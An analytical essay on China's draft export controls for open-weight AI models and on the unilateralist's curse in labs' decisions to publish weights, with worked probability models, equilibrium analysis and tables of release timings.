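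Whether a model meets the top-ten condition can depend on the choice of evaluation and the date of export. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 13th overall on Agent Arena but far higher on some other tests. Because the ranking applies on the day of export, a developer could avoid needing a licence for a smaller model by waiting until rivals pushed it out of the top ten, as long as it stayed under the other two limits. Waiting would not exempt Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its 2.8 trillion parameters exceed one of those limits.

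In July, Schaefer wondered whether posting weights online would count as an export. The draft implies that it does. The exemption for public technology covers weights that are already online, including those of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not the first publication of a new model. Token Runner points out that the ministry lists new open-source releases among the cases for automatic licensing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, described the procedure as "immediate reporting and export".

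Automatic licences would give officials a record of each release and an established point at which to intervene, though for now they may be a formality. The ministry has also said it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). If it later replaced automatic approval with case-by-case review for models over the thresholds, the system would be close to Chen's middle tier.

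The two entries on cyberattacks are harder to interpret because they could apply only to tools built for writing malware or finding vulnerabilities, or also to general coding models, which can do both. If officials applied them to general models, the ban on exporting malicious-code technology could matter more than the size limits. The ministry said that these technologies could threaten critical infrastructure, but it is unclear from the published explanations how officials would treat a general model.

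Most of the draft was a proposal open for comment until 15 November, but one part applied at once. From 16 October, companies had to register on the ministry's online system before exporting any of the listed technologies, and to register exports already under way. Registration is not a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open-source release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had done so for some of its models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market to the company.

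### What the labs published afterwards

The labs' own releases are a better guide to the policy's early effect than officials' assurances.

| Model | On sale | Weights public | Gap | Stage of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | Ministry talks under way |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August | Within a week | Under 7 days | After the first reports of the talks |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | 14 days | After the first reports of the talks |
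| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days | Interim registration in force |
| Qwen4-Max | November | Withheld | None | Interim registration in force |

The talks did not immediately stop the release of weights. Two of the three companies that took part, Alibaba and Z.ai, published the weights of their strongest models within two months of the first reports of the talks. The third, ByteDance, already kept its Doubao models closed.

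GLM-5.3 also tested official tolerance much more than Kimi K3 did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it the best at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it evaluated, about four months behind the American frontier. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. The two models' results were close, although the tests were run in isolation and not against real systems.

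Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber skills had advanced faster than it expected during the last stage of training. This makes it harder to infer official policy from the release, because regulators may have known and accepted the risk, or they may have learned of the model's abilities too late to act. The October draft, which has two entries on cyber tools, came seven weeks after Z.ai released the weights. GLM-5.3 may have influenced the draft, but officials had been working on export limits since before its launch, and the draft does not mention the model.

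Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese model over the parameter threshold whose weights came out under the interim rule. Schaefer had guessed in July that Beijing would compromise by letting a lab offer a new model online at once but holding back the weights for a security assessment. The gaps in the table appear to fit that pattern, but Moonshot had announced both publication dates in advance, and it waited only a day longer to release the weights after the new rule than before it. If registration delayed the weights, the effect was too small to see in two releases.

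Moonshot may also have removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it expected trouble from regulators. The draft can't have prompted this, because the model went on sale only a week later and the filtering must have come earlier. The summer's talks could have contributed, as could the firm's own concern or a wish to reassure foreign customers.

### What the government stands to gain and lose

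The government's choice can be written in the same way as a firm's. It permits a release if

G + Q + P > rX + E + V.

The gains are influence abroad (G), support for domestic chipmakers (Q) and relief from scarce computing power (P). Among the drawbacks, X is the harm that cyberattacks using the model could do to Chinese interests, and r is the share of it that attackers could not have caused with another model. E is the loss from technology leaking to foreign competitors, and V is the value of being able to change or withdraw the model later. Each term compares publishing the weights with offering the same model as a hosted service, which the October draft does not control.

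Influence is probably Beijing's largest gain from open releases. Twenty-nine countries joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members in July. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that Beijing set up a decade earlier, except that it offers access to models instead of loans. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries using Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards that come with them. There is foreign demand for these models. When Hugging Face had to investigate an attack on its site in July, the filters on hosted commercial models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so its staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Schaefer thinks a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum Chinese technology has ever had abroad.

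The gain for chipmakers is also plausible. When a model's weights are public, Huawei and others can tune their chips and software to run it well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that four Huawei chips were needed to match one from Nvidia, so there is plenty to improve. Yet a lab could give its weights to Chinese chipmakers without publishing them. Cheung and Wang also stress that banks, ministries and the army can run a model offline on secret data, but that doesn't require global release either. Both advantages are therefore only weak reasons to publish weights globally, although weights held by thousands of Chinese organisations would be difficult to keep within China.

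Liang put China's computing power at 5 percent of America's, a gap that he thought left the country two years behind. He was trying to raise money for more computing power, but spending figures also show a large gap. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, compared with under $40 billion for the equivalent Chinese firms. Publishing weights partly makes up for this, because developers elsewhere improve the models and, as with Kimi K3, outside hosts serve some of the users.

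Disagreement about the downside of a release is mostly about r. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because hardly anyone has the computing power to use them in a way that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This argument works for the threat from the American government, but less well for criminals, who can rent machines by the hour but can't use America's best models without their developers watching. Their alternative to a newly released model is the best model already public. So r is high for a release that is much better than existing public models, and close to zero for one that only matches an existing public model, whichever country that model came from.

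V matters because, as Schaefer says, China has spent years presenting itself as a responsible power and could be blamed if someone used a Chinese model to attack another country. E has grown as Chinese models have improved, because foreign firms can now learn more from them.

As models improve, influence grows along with the danger, so the inequality doesn't by itself imply that the government must eventually stop weight releases. It does suggest that delaying them is attractive. If a lab offers a model online first and publishes the weights a few weeks later, the country keeps most of the influence and the chip support, and officials have time to look for serious problems while they can still stop the release.

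### One state or many offices

Different parts of the Chinese government are responsible for different terms in an inequality like this, which treats China as a single actor that adds them all up. The Commerce Ministry handles technology leaving the country. It led the talks and issued the draft with the Science Ministry. The state planning agency blocked the Manus sale, but it also wrote an action plan for sharing AI with developing countries. On 21 August, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published a plan to help Chinese digital companies, including AI firms, compete internationally, as a later Trivium China Podcast discussed. Labs want foreign customers and investors, and they know more about their models than any ministry does.

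China's earlier AI rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media grew out of the Communist Party's worries about online content, but many other people shaped the details. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and researchers at technology companies argued over the rules for a long time before they took effect.

The October draft also shows signs of bargaining. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who took part in the consultations said that the control points for some AI items had changed after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Their account appeared on Yuyuan Tantian, which had an interest in presenting the ministries as responsive, but it fits what happened between June and October. Officials started with options that included barring public release and ended with automatic licences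 for open source and no controls on hosted access, which is roughly what the labs would have asked for.

If China is one actor, Webster's inference from Kimi K3 is strong, because leaders who could have stopped the release and didn't must have accepted it. If several offices have to agree, the weights may have come out while they were still arguing, and the absence of an objection is weaker evidence that leaders accepted the release. Schaefer's description of regulators who had not yet worked out what foreigners could extract from an open model supports the second view. Regulators also had no general AI law to guide them. The national legislature had put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

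For people who depend on Chinese weights, bargaining between ministries and firms is more reassuring than control by a single actor, who could stop all releases overnight. Through bargaining, firms learn what officials are planning and can win exceptions, and some of this reaches the press. Bargaining also better describes how the 2026 rules were drafted, but that description would probably no longer hold after a serious attack, when the top leadership could overrule both the ministries and the firms.

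### What might change the policy

Observers have been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Webster considers two kinds of event that could cause one.

Webster thinks political dissent is an unlikely trigger. Opponents of the Communist Party who used an open model to get around censorship and organise, as the usual argument supposes, would still have to reach other people through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor what they write. Chinese developers also train their models to refuse some political requests. Users can remove these refusals, as they can any others, but running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a dissident who assembled it would be conspicuous. If discontent were wide enough to overwhelm the police, Webster argues, it would threaten the Party with or without AI.

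He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a much more plausible trigger. He calls it "entirely possible" that models' coding and agentic skills will at some point lead Beijing to favour control, though by August this had evidently not happened.

Some analysts expect Beijing to restrict open releases as Chinese models improve. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as those models approach the frontier. Regulators have no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities, so they may set the wrong threshold, and a dangerous model approved by mistake will spread worldwide. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might make the same calculation as the United States and find models with Mythos's cyber and biological risks too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Vivek Chilukuri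 of CNAS saw the October draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights.

GLM-5.3 counts against the simplest version of this argument, because Z.ai was able to publish it even though it came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting software in Anthropic's tests. The argument may still prove right later, since a government can tolerate a danger until an incident does serious damage. Chilukuri's reading of the draft is fair if "shift" means that officials now want to know about each release beforehand, but harder to defend if it means that they want fewer releases, because the draft offers open source an automatic licence.

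In July, Gradient Flow advised against relying on a single family of Chinese models. It expected the first real sign of restrictions to come from how the labs released their next models rather than from a sudden ban. The evidence since then is mixed, as Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on schedule but Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Moonshot's next decision would be more informative than Alibaba's, because Moonshot has more to lose by staying closed. If Moonshot launched a model over the thresholds and then missed an announced publication date without giving a commercial reason, official intervention would be a likely explanation.

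## The unilateralist's curse in release decisions

An order from Beijing would bind every Chinese lab at once. Without one, each lab decides for itself, and a capability becomes public as soon as any lab that has it publishes its weights. If ten labs have similar models and nine think releasing the weights would do more harm than good, the tenth can still release its own.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse as follows: when any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action that affects them all, the action happens more often than it should. One of its examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed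 large areas of farmland. An example closer to publishing weights is the *Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and printed the explanation in 1979. Only four governments were thought to know the secret, and all had kept it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine was wrong.

### How the model works

Let V be the true value of a release to the world, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Each of the N actors estimates this value as V plus an error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of each other and zero on average. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

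1. If V is negative, an actor publishes by mistake only when its error is larger than −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V).
2. It correctly holds back with probability F(−V).
3. Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ.
4. At least one actor therefore publishes with probability P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor publishes by mistake 16 percent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one does so is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. Each of the ten is as careful as the single actor, and none is biased towards publishing. The risk rises because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of ten estimates is usually too high.

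The chance of a mistaken release depends on how large the harm is relative to the actors' errors in estimating it. If V is −2 and the errors stay the same, the chance that at least one of five actors publishes by mistake is only 11 percent. But if the harm and the errors are both ten times their original size, the chance is 58 percent again. A disastrous release is therefore as likely as a mildly harmful one if the actors' uncertainty grows in proportion to the harm. This is roughly the case with biological misuse, where the feared harm is enormous and there is little evidence.

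The same arithmetic makes a good release more likely when several actors can each make it. If V is +1, a single actor wrongly withholds the model 16 percent of the time, but the chance that all five do so is about one in 10,000. People who fear losing access to open models can reasonably count this as an advantage of having many developers.

### When labs make the same mistakes

Real labs' errors aren't independent. They read the same research and often run the same tests. One can represent this by splitting each lab's error into a shared part, C, and a part of its own, eᵢ:

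dᵢ = √ρ C + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ

Both parts have a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two labs' errors. The table gives the chance that at least one lab publishes when V is −1.

| Number of labs | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 30% | 16% |

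When labs rely on the same tests, their errors become correlated, which weakens the unilateralist's curse but also makes its best remedy, averaging the labs' estimates, less effective. Ten labs that always make the same mistake are no more likely to publish a harmful model than one lab, but their agreement is also no better evidence than one lab's opinion. If five labs averaged their estimates, they would publish by mistake about 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and 10 percent of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

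OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss shows how such a shared error could arise. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. If the test poorly predicts what a would-be attacker could do, any lab that relies on it will misjudge the danger in the same direction.

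That direction may often be optimistic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "capability overhang", in which people improve a model after its release until it can do much more than the first safety tests suggested. A developer that tests only the model it is about to upload would then underestimate the harm on average. If every lab in the example overestimated V by 0.5, a single lab would publish by mistake 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five independent labs would do so 84 percent of the time. The extra risk from optimism is separate from the curse because it also affects a lone developer.

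### A higher bar for acting

An actor that knows about the curse can demand more than a barely positive estimate. If every actor publishes only when its estimate exceeds a bar T, the formula becomes

P = 1 − F(T − V)ᴺ.

With five independent actors and V at −1, a bar of 0.83 brings the chance of a mistaken release back to 16 percent, the same as for one actor with no bar. Ten actors need a bar of about 1.12. Raising the bar blocks few good releases, because only one actor has to clear it. When V is +1, the chance that all five actors fall short of 0.83 is 1.5 percent, compared with 16 percent for one actor with no bar.

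The best bar depends on how common good and bad releases are. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case where V follows a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors. The bar that maximises the expected benefit is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. At that bar, four actors publish a model with a value of −1 about 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the bar. Actors with correlated errors would need a lower bar, and those with identical errors would need none.

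Without prompting, people don't seem to demand much more certainty before acting alone when more people could do the same. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on people who share a goal, have different information, and can each impose an outcome on the group. In one of them, the group opened box A unless any member insisted on box B, and each member had a private hint of known reliability about which box held the prize. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava's simulation fitted to that experiment, people insist on box B once they are about 76 percent sure in a group of three and 77 percent sure in a group of forty. Over the same range, the best threshold, if everyone else also uses it, rises from about 75 to 96 percent. The participants were playing for small sums, and a lab with a safety team may do better, but only if it considers how many other labs could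 make the same release.

### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under it, an actor who wants to serve the common good and could act alone should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the extra action the curse would otherwise cause. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

In collective deliberation, the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This is the best method when it works, since it removes errors instead of compensating for them. But sharing takes time, people can still disagree afterwards, and the information may itself be dangerous. A lab that has learned how its model breaks into hospital networks can't circulate the details widely without causing some of the harm it fears.

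The second way, meta-rationality, needs no communication. Each actor considers how far to trust its own estimate if that estimate is the highest of all, and adjusts it accordingly, much as an experienced bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. The higher bar is a simple version of this. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that if all the actors reason this way, a harmful release does not necessarily become certain as their number grows. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

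Under moral deference, an actor can still believe that a release is good but lets the group decide, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person act, makes a mistaken release no more likely with five actors than with one. A majority vote lowers the risk further, to 3 percent in the five-actor example if the errors are independent. Where no vote is possible, each actor can imagine one and publish only if it expects a majority in favour. American microbiologists practised deference in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February had agreed on safety guidelines.

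Actors can also defer to an existing institution. AI has few suitable ones, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that American labs would at first voluntarily submit frontier models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would develop the tests. This could replace several separate judgements with a single better-informed one, although an error in the body's tests would then affect every lab. A national body would also leave foreign labs free to publish. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that if everyone defers to national law, countries take the place of the individual actors, and the most permissive country decides.

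Who votes matters as much as the voting rule. Five labs that could publish a dangerous model might vote three to two to do so, while nearly everyone who would suffer the consequences objects. They could just as well vote to withhold weights that most people affected would want released, because most of the labs with the strongest models earn their money from closed services, and the hospitals, researchers and small companies that would benefit have no vote. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas add in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that the principle makes it easier for groups that are already powerful to coordinate. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. An agreement among closed developers to withhold weights might be prudent, but it would also protect them from competition from free models.

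### Whether institutions already solve the problem

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters often, because society rarely depends on each person judging correctly. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, but a market needs them to try. Although a single city could perhaps afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates, Armstrong finds it hard to imagine one doing so over the world's objections, since countries have learned to negotiate about such things.

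The best reply is in Armstrong's own list of exceptions. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. Also, once a model's weights are published, there is no later stage of testing at which someone could withdraw it. A developer can create a short testing stage by hosting the model for a couple of weeks before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did.

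Armstrong's distinction between large and small companies doesn't carry over to open weights. He says that giants such as Google should worry more, because a small company's product reaches fewer people and regulators can deal with it afterwards. Moonshot is a start-up without enough chips to serve its customers, yet anyone can download its models, and no regulator can delete all the copies.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, is a more direct challenge. It lists people who did great good by acting against the prevailing view, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay argues that most people are already too reluctant to act alone, because they want to fit in and fear punishment, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere. It adds that where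 real danger exists, as with weapons technology, the harm is widely understood and misguided altruists are at most a small part of the problem. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a release should argue from its specific harms.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical case for unilateral action, and the 2013 version of their paper even grants that, under their principle, it seems Galileo should have stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. But people may remember the successes better than the failures, and the curse may have done good in the past only because it offset excessive deference to authority. If that deference persists, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. Several of the essay's examples also fall outside the model, which assumes that people share aims but may misjudge how to achieve them. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's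 aims.

Commenters on the essay replied that past benefits from acting alone are a poor guide once a single act can have irreversible global effects. This seems the most useful reply for open weights. One commenter suggested thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, so that people keep forming independent opinions but combine them before an important decision.

The essay is right that the outcome depends on what else holds people back. In AI, the main restraint on developers is probably money rather than deference, since a closed flagship model can be worth more to its owner than an open one. That may already offset part of the curse at firms such as Alibaba and Meta. Acting alone can also spread something good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if one state found a way to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and shared it, others would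 probably adopt it, which the paper calls the flipside of the curse. The same would be true of a safeguard that survived fine-tuning.

### Which release decisions fit

The unilateralist's curse best describes decisions in which the actors want the same thing, each can act alone, and nobody can undo the act. Publishing weights clearly meets the last condition. The curse also applies to reversible acts, though it is milder. For example, a mistaken launch of a hosted model can do harm until the developer shuts it down.

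Most developers can also act alone, within the limits their governments set. N is the number of developers that could publish a particular capability at a particular time and would consider doing so, not the number of firms that publish weights. Anthropic has never released a Claude model's weights, so including it would exaggerate the risk. At the open frontier, N may be only one or two. It grows as other labs reach the same level, so a harmful release can become more likely even if no lab becomes less careful. Once one lab has published, the curse mostly stops mattering for that capability, because a second release of similar weights adds little.

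The unilateralist's curse assumes that the actors share aims, and this is the assumption that fits release decisions least well. Microsoft's open letter defends open weights as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, which Moonshot would presumably consider a drawback. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* observes that not everyone in the world accepts the story about AI's dangers that Americans hear most. Some of that disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could reduce it. The rest is about whose interests count, so the labs have no single V to estimate.

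Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is probably the closest example so far of the unilateralist's curse. The model was nearly as good at exploiting software as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and its cyber skills had surprised even Z.ai. Z.ai seems to have misjudged what its model could do and published capabilities that a more cautious developer had withheld. But Z.ai also had commercial reasons to publish, Anthropic would not have released the weights in any case, and nobody has shown that the release did more harm than good.

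### Mistakes, profit and fear of rivals

A harmful release need not be a mistake. A lab may understand the harm perfectly well and publish because other people will bear most of it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a private lab's payoff from a release policy as

U = π − χJ,

where π is profit, J is the total harm and χ is the share of the harm that the lab itself bears. Suppose publishing earns a lab $50 million more than staying closed and causes $200 million of harm, of which the lab bears a tenth. It gains $30 million by publishing, and more accurate tests would not change its mind. Making it liable for a larger share of the harm might.

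The same self-interest can keep a model closed when releasing it would benefit society. Commey's measure of social welfare includes benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, which go mostly to users. If a closed service earned the lab $50 million more than publication would, and publication was worth $300 million to everyone else after subtracting the harm, the lab would still withhold the weights. Private profit therefore causes too much release of some models and too little of others, whereas the curse always pushes towards release when any one lab can release the weights on its own.

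Fear that a rival will publish first can cause a harmful release even when every lab would prefer that none of them published. Suppose two labs each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both publish, while a lab that publishes alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each lab does better by publishing, so both publish and get 1. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this argument about racing to develop AI. It adds that the argument requires every actor both to estimate the risk accurately and to expect to do better if all hold back than if all race. The second condition may not hold for open weights, since a start-up that attracts customers because its models are open may prefer that everyone publish.

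A lab can also be right that its own restraint would achieve little. R Street's *Model Panic*, which opposes limits on open models, asks whether restricting access to a capability controls it or only controls "who can use it easily". If a rival is about to release an equivalent model, one more release does little extra harm. But every lab can say this about the others, and if labs act on it, they help bring about the releases they predicted.

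Outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that when Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3, observers also expected a new DeepSeek model soon. Moonshot may have thought the release harmless, wanted the customers, or hurried to get ahead of DeepSeek, and all three could be true. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate, so developers' public reasons don't settle the matter. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Shared testing helps prevent mistakes but doesn't stop a lab that profits from the harm, and only an agreement that covers the rivals would slow a race.

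### When any one actor can say no

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse. If an initiative needs everyone's consent, the party with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and too few initiatives go ahead. They cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from a mistaken view of the common good. In the mirror image of the earlier example, where a release has a true value of +1 and five reviewers must all approve it, at least one will wrongly block it 58 percent of the time.

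A firm's release can face vetoes from its safety team, its board and its government. These vetoes do little harm as long as other firms can publish similar models. Suppose each of five firms has three reviewers who must all agree to a release, and all fifteen make independent errors. At least one firm would publish a harmful model (V = −1) only 2 percent of the time and a good model (V = +1) 99 percent of the time. Reviewers who share an office and use the same tests won't be independent, so the real figures would be worse.

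The result changes if the same three reviewers decide for all five firms, as three ministries with separate vetoes could do for every lab in one country. They would still stop nearly all the harmful releases, but they would also block about 40 percent of the good ones, and users would then depend on a lab in another country publishing something similar.

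## What careful actors do when their choice may be decisive

The unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues define it, applies when each actor follows its own judgement and ignores what it could learn from the others' choices. A more careful lab would recognise that its choice is decisive only if every other lab holds back, because an equivalent model from any of them would make the capability public anyway. If the others held back because they judged the release harmful, their decisions are evidence that the lab should hold back too.

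This reasoning comes from a theory of jury voting that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 1998. When a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore infer that the others saw evidence of guilt, and vote to convict too. In their model, a jury that needs unanimity can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applies the theory to the unilateralist's curse. Withholding a capability is like convicting, since everyone has to agree to it, and a lab that publishes is like the one juror who votes to acquit.

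### Why neither simple rule is stable

Suppose fifteen actors could each publish the same thing, which is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each actor forms a private judgement that is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They all want the same outcome, and publishing something harmful is as bad as withholding something good. An actor should therefore publish if the release is more likely to be good than harmful.

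Suppose first that all fifteen actors follow their own judgement, and consider one that judges the release good. Its choice matters only if the other fourteen all judged the release harmful. In that case, its own judgement triples the odds that the release is good, but each of theirs divides the odds by three, leaving the odds at about 1 to 1.6 million. It should therefore withhold the weights despite its own judgement, so it is not an equilibrium for all fifteen to follow their own judgement.

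Now suppose that all the actors see this and decide to stay silent whatever they think. The others' silence then carries no information. An actor with a favourable judgement is 75 percent sure that the release is good and knows that nobody else will publish, so it should publish. Constant silence therefore isn't an equilibrium either, at least with the losses assumed here. If a harmful release were more than three times as bad as missing a good one, 75 percent confidence would not justify publishing, and constant silence would be an equilibrium.

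### Publishing some of the time

There is an equilibrium between the two rules. Actors with an unfavourable judgement stay silent, and those with a favourable one publish with some probability σ. A single actor is then silent with probability 1 − 0.75σ if the release is good and 1 − 0.25σ if it is harmful. For an actor to be willing to publish only some of the time, it must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. That requires the release to be equally likely to be good or harmful, given the actor's favourable judgement and the silence of the other fourteen:

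0.75(1 − 0.75σ)¹⁴ = 0.25(1 − 0.25σ)¹⁴

Dividing both sides by 0.25(1 − 0.75σ)¹⁴ and taking the fourteenth root gives

(1 − 0.25σ) / (1 − 0.75σ) = 3^(1/14) ≈ 1.082,

so σ is about 0.145. An actor who favours the release should publish about 15 percent of the time. At least one of the fifteen then publishes a harmful model with probability 1 − (1 − 0.25σ)¹⁵, or 43 percent. All of them withhold a good one with probability (1 − 0.75σ)¹⁵, or 18 percent.

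| Rule for the fifteen actors | Harmful release happens | Good release missed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost never | 49% |
| Nobody ever publishes | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Those in favour publish 15% of the time | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the chance of a harmful release, but fifteen careful actors still make more mistakes on average than one actor deciding alone. Each has useful information but can share it only by publishing. Leaving the decision to one chosen actor is also an equilibrium, but the others need to know who that actor is.

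Adding more actors hardly changes the result. With five, a harmful release happens 43 percent of the time and the group misses a good one 14 percent of the time. As the number of actors grows without limit, these figures approach 42 and 19 percent. The relative severity of the two errors matters much more. If a harmful release is twice as bad as a missed good one, the fifteen actors publish on a favourable judgement only 6 percent of the time. Harmful releases fall to 19 percent, but the group misses more than half of the good ones. More accurate judgements reduce both errors, to 24 and 7 percent at 90 percent accuracy when the two errors are equally bad.

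### When judgements come in degrees

It would be odd for a safety team to test a model for months and then decide at random whether to publish it. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) shows that the randomness comes mostly from reducing each judgement to yes or no. When jurors can be more or less convinced, each votes according to a cut-off in equilibrium, and only a juror exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between the two votes. No other rule shared by all the jurors would serve them better. Careful labs with the same aims would therefore choose the higher bar described earlier for themselves.

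A cut-off helps a great deal, because an actor that is barely in favour does not publish, while one with strong evidence does. Suppose a release is worth either +0.67 or −0.67, and the errors in the actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor that looks only at whether its estimate is positive or negative is still right 75 percent of the time. In equilibrium, each of the fifteen actors publishes only if its estimate exceeds about 1.68, when its own evidence makes it at least about 91 percent sure that the release is good. A harmful model is then released 13 percent of the time, and a good one is withheld 8 percent of the time. Both figures are less than half of those for yes-or-no judgements, and fifteen actors now do better than one.

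Duggan and Martinelli also conclude that under unanimity the chance of a mistake never approaches zero, however large the jury. This holds for yes-or-no judgements because no single judgement can be overwhelming. With bell-curve errors, the chance does approach zero, because if the release is good, a large enough group will usually include someone with very strong evidence for it. With 150 actors, the two error rates fall to about 6 and 3 percent.

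Majority voting is still much better than either version, because it uses every actor's judgement. The actors may not need a binding vote. According to Duggan and Martinelli, Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* notes that a single non-binding straw vote lets jurors with yes-or-no judgements share everything they know. Fifteen labs could each report whether their tests favoured release, then follow the majority. This works because the jurors in the model want the same verdict. But a lab that would lose customers to a rival's free model has a reason to report an unfavourable result, whatever its tests found.

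### What jurors and oil companies do

People seem to reason this way to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) set groups of three or six people a task like a jury's and gave each member private information. They varied whether conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could confer before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

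The group results fitted the theory less well. The theory predicts more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer, possibly because a few members kept following their own information and a single vote to acquit blocks a unanimous conviction. Similarly, a model could still be released even if most labs held back.

In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues described earlier, people acted at about the same level of confidence in groups of three and of forty, which seems to conflict with the preceding results. But that level was close to the best one for groups of three, so the two sets of results are compatible if people allow for others' judgements in a small group but fail to adjust as the group grows. That failure would do limited harm at the open frontier, where only a few labs could publish a comparable model.

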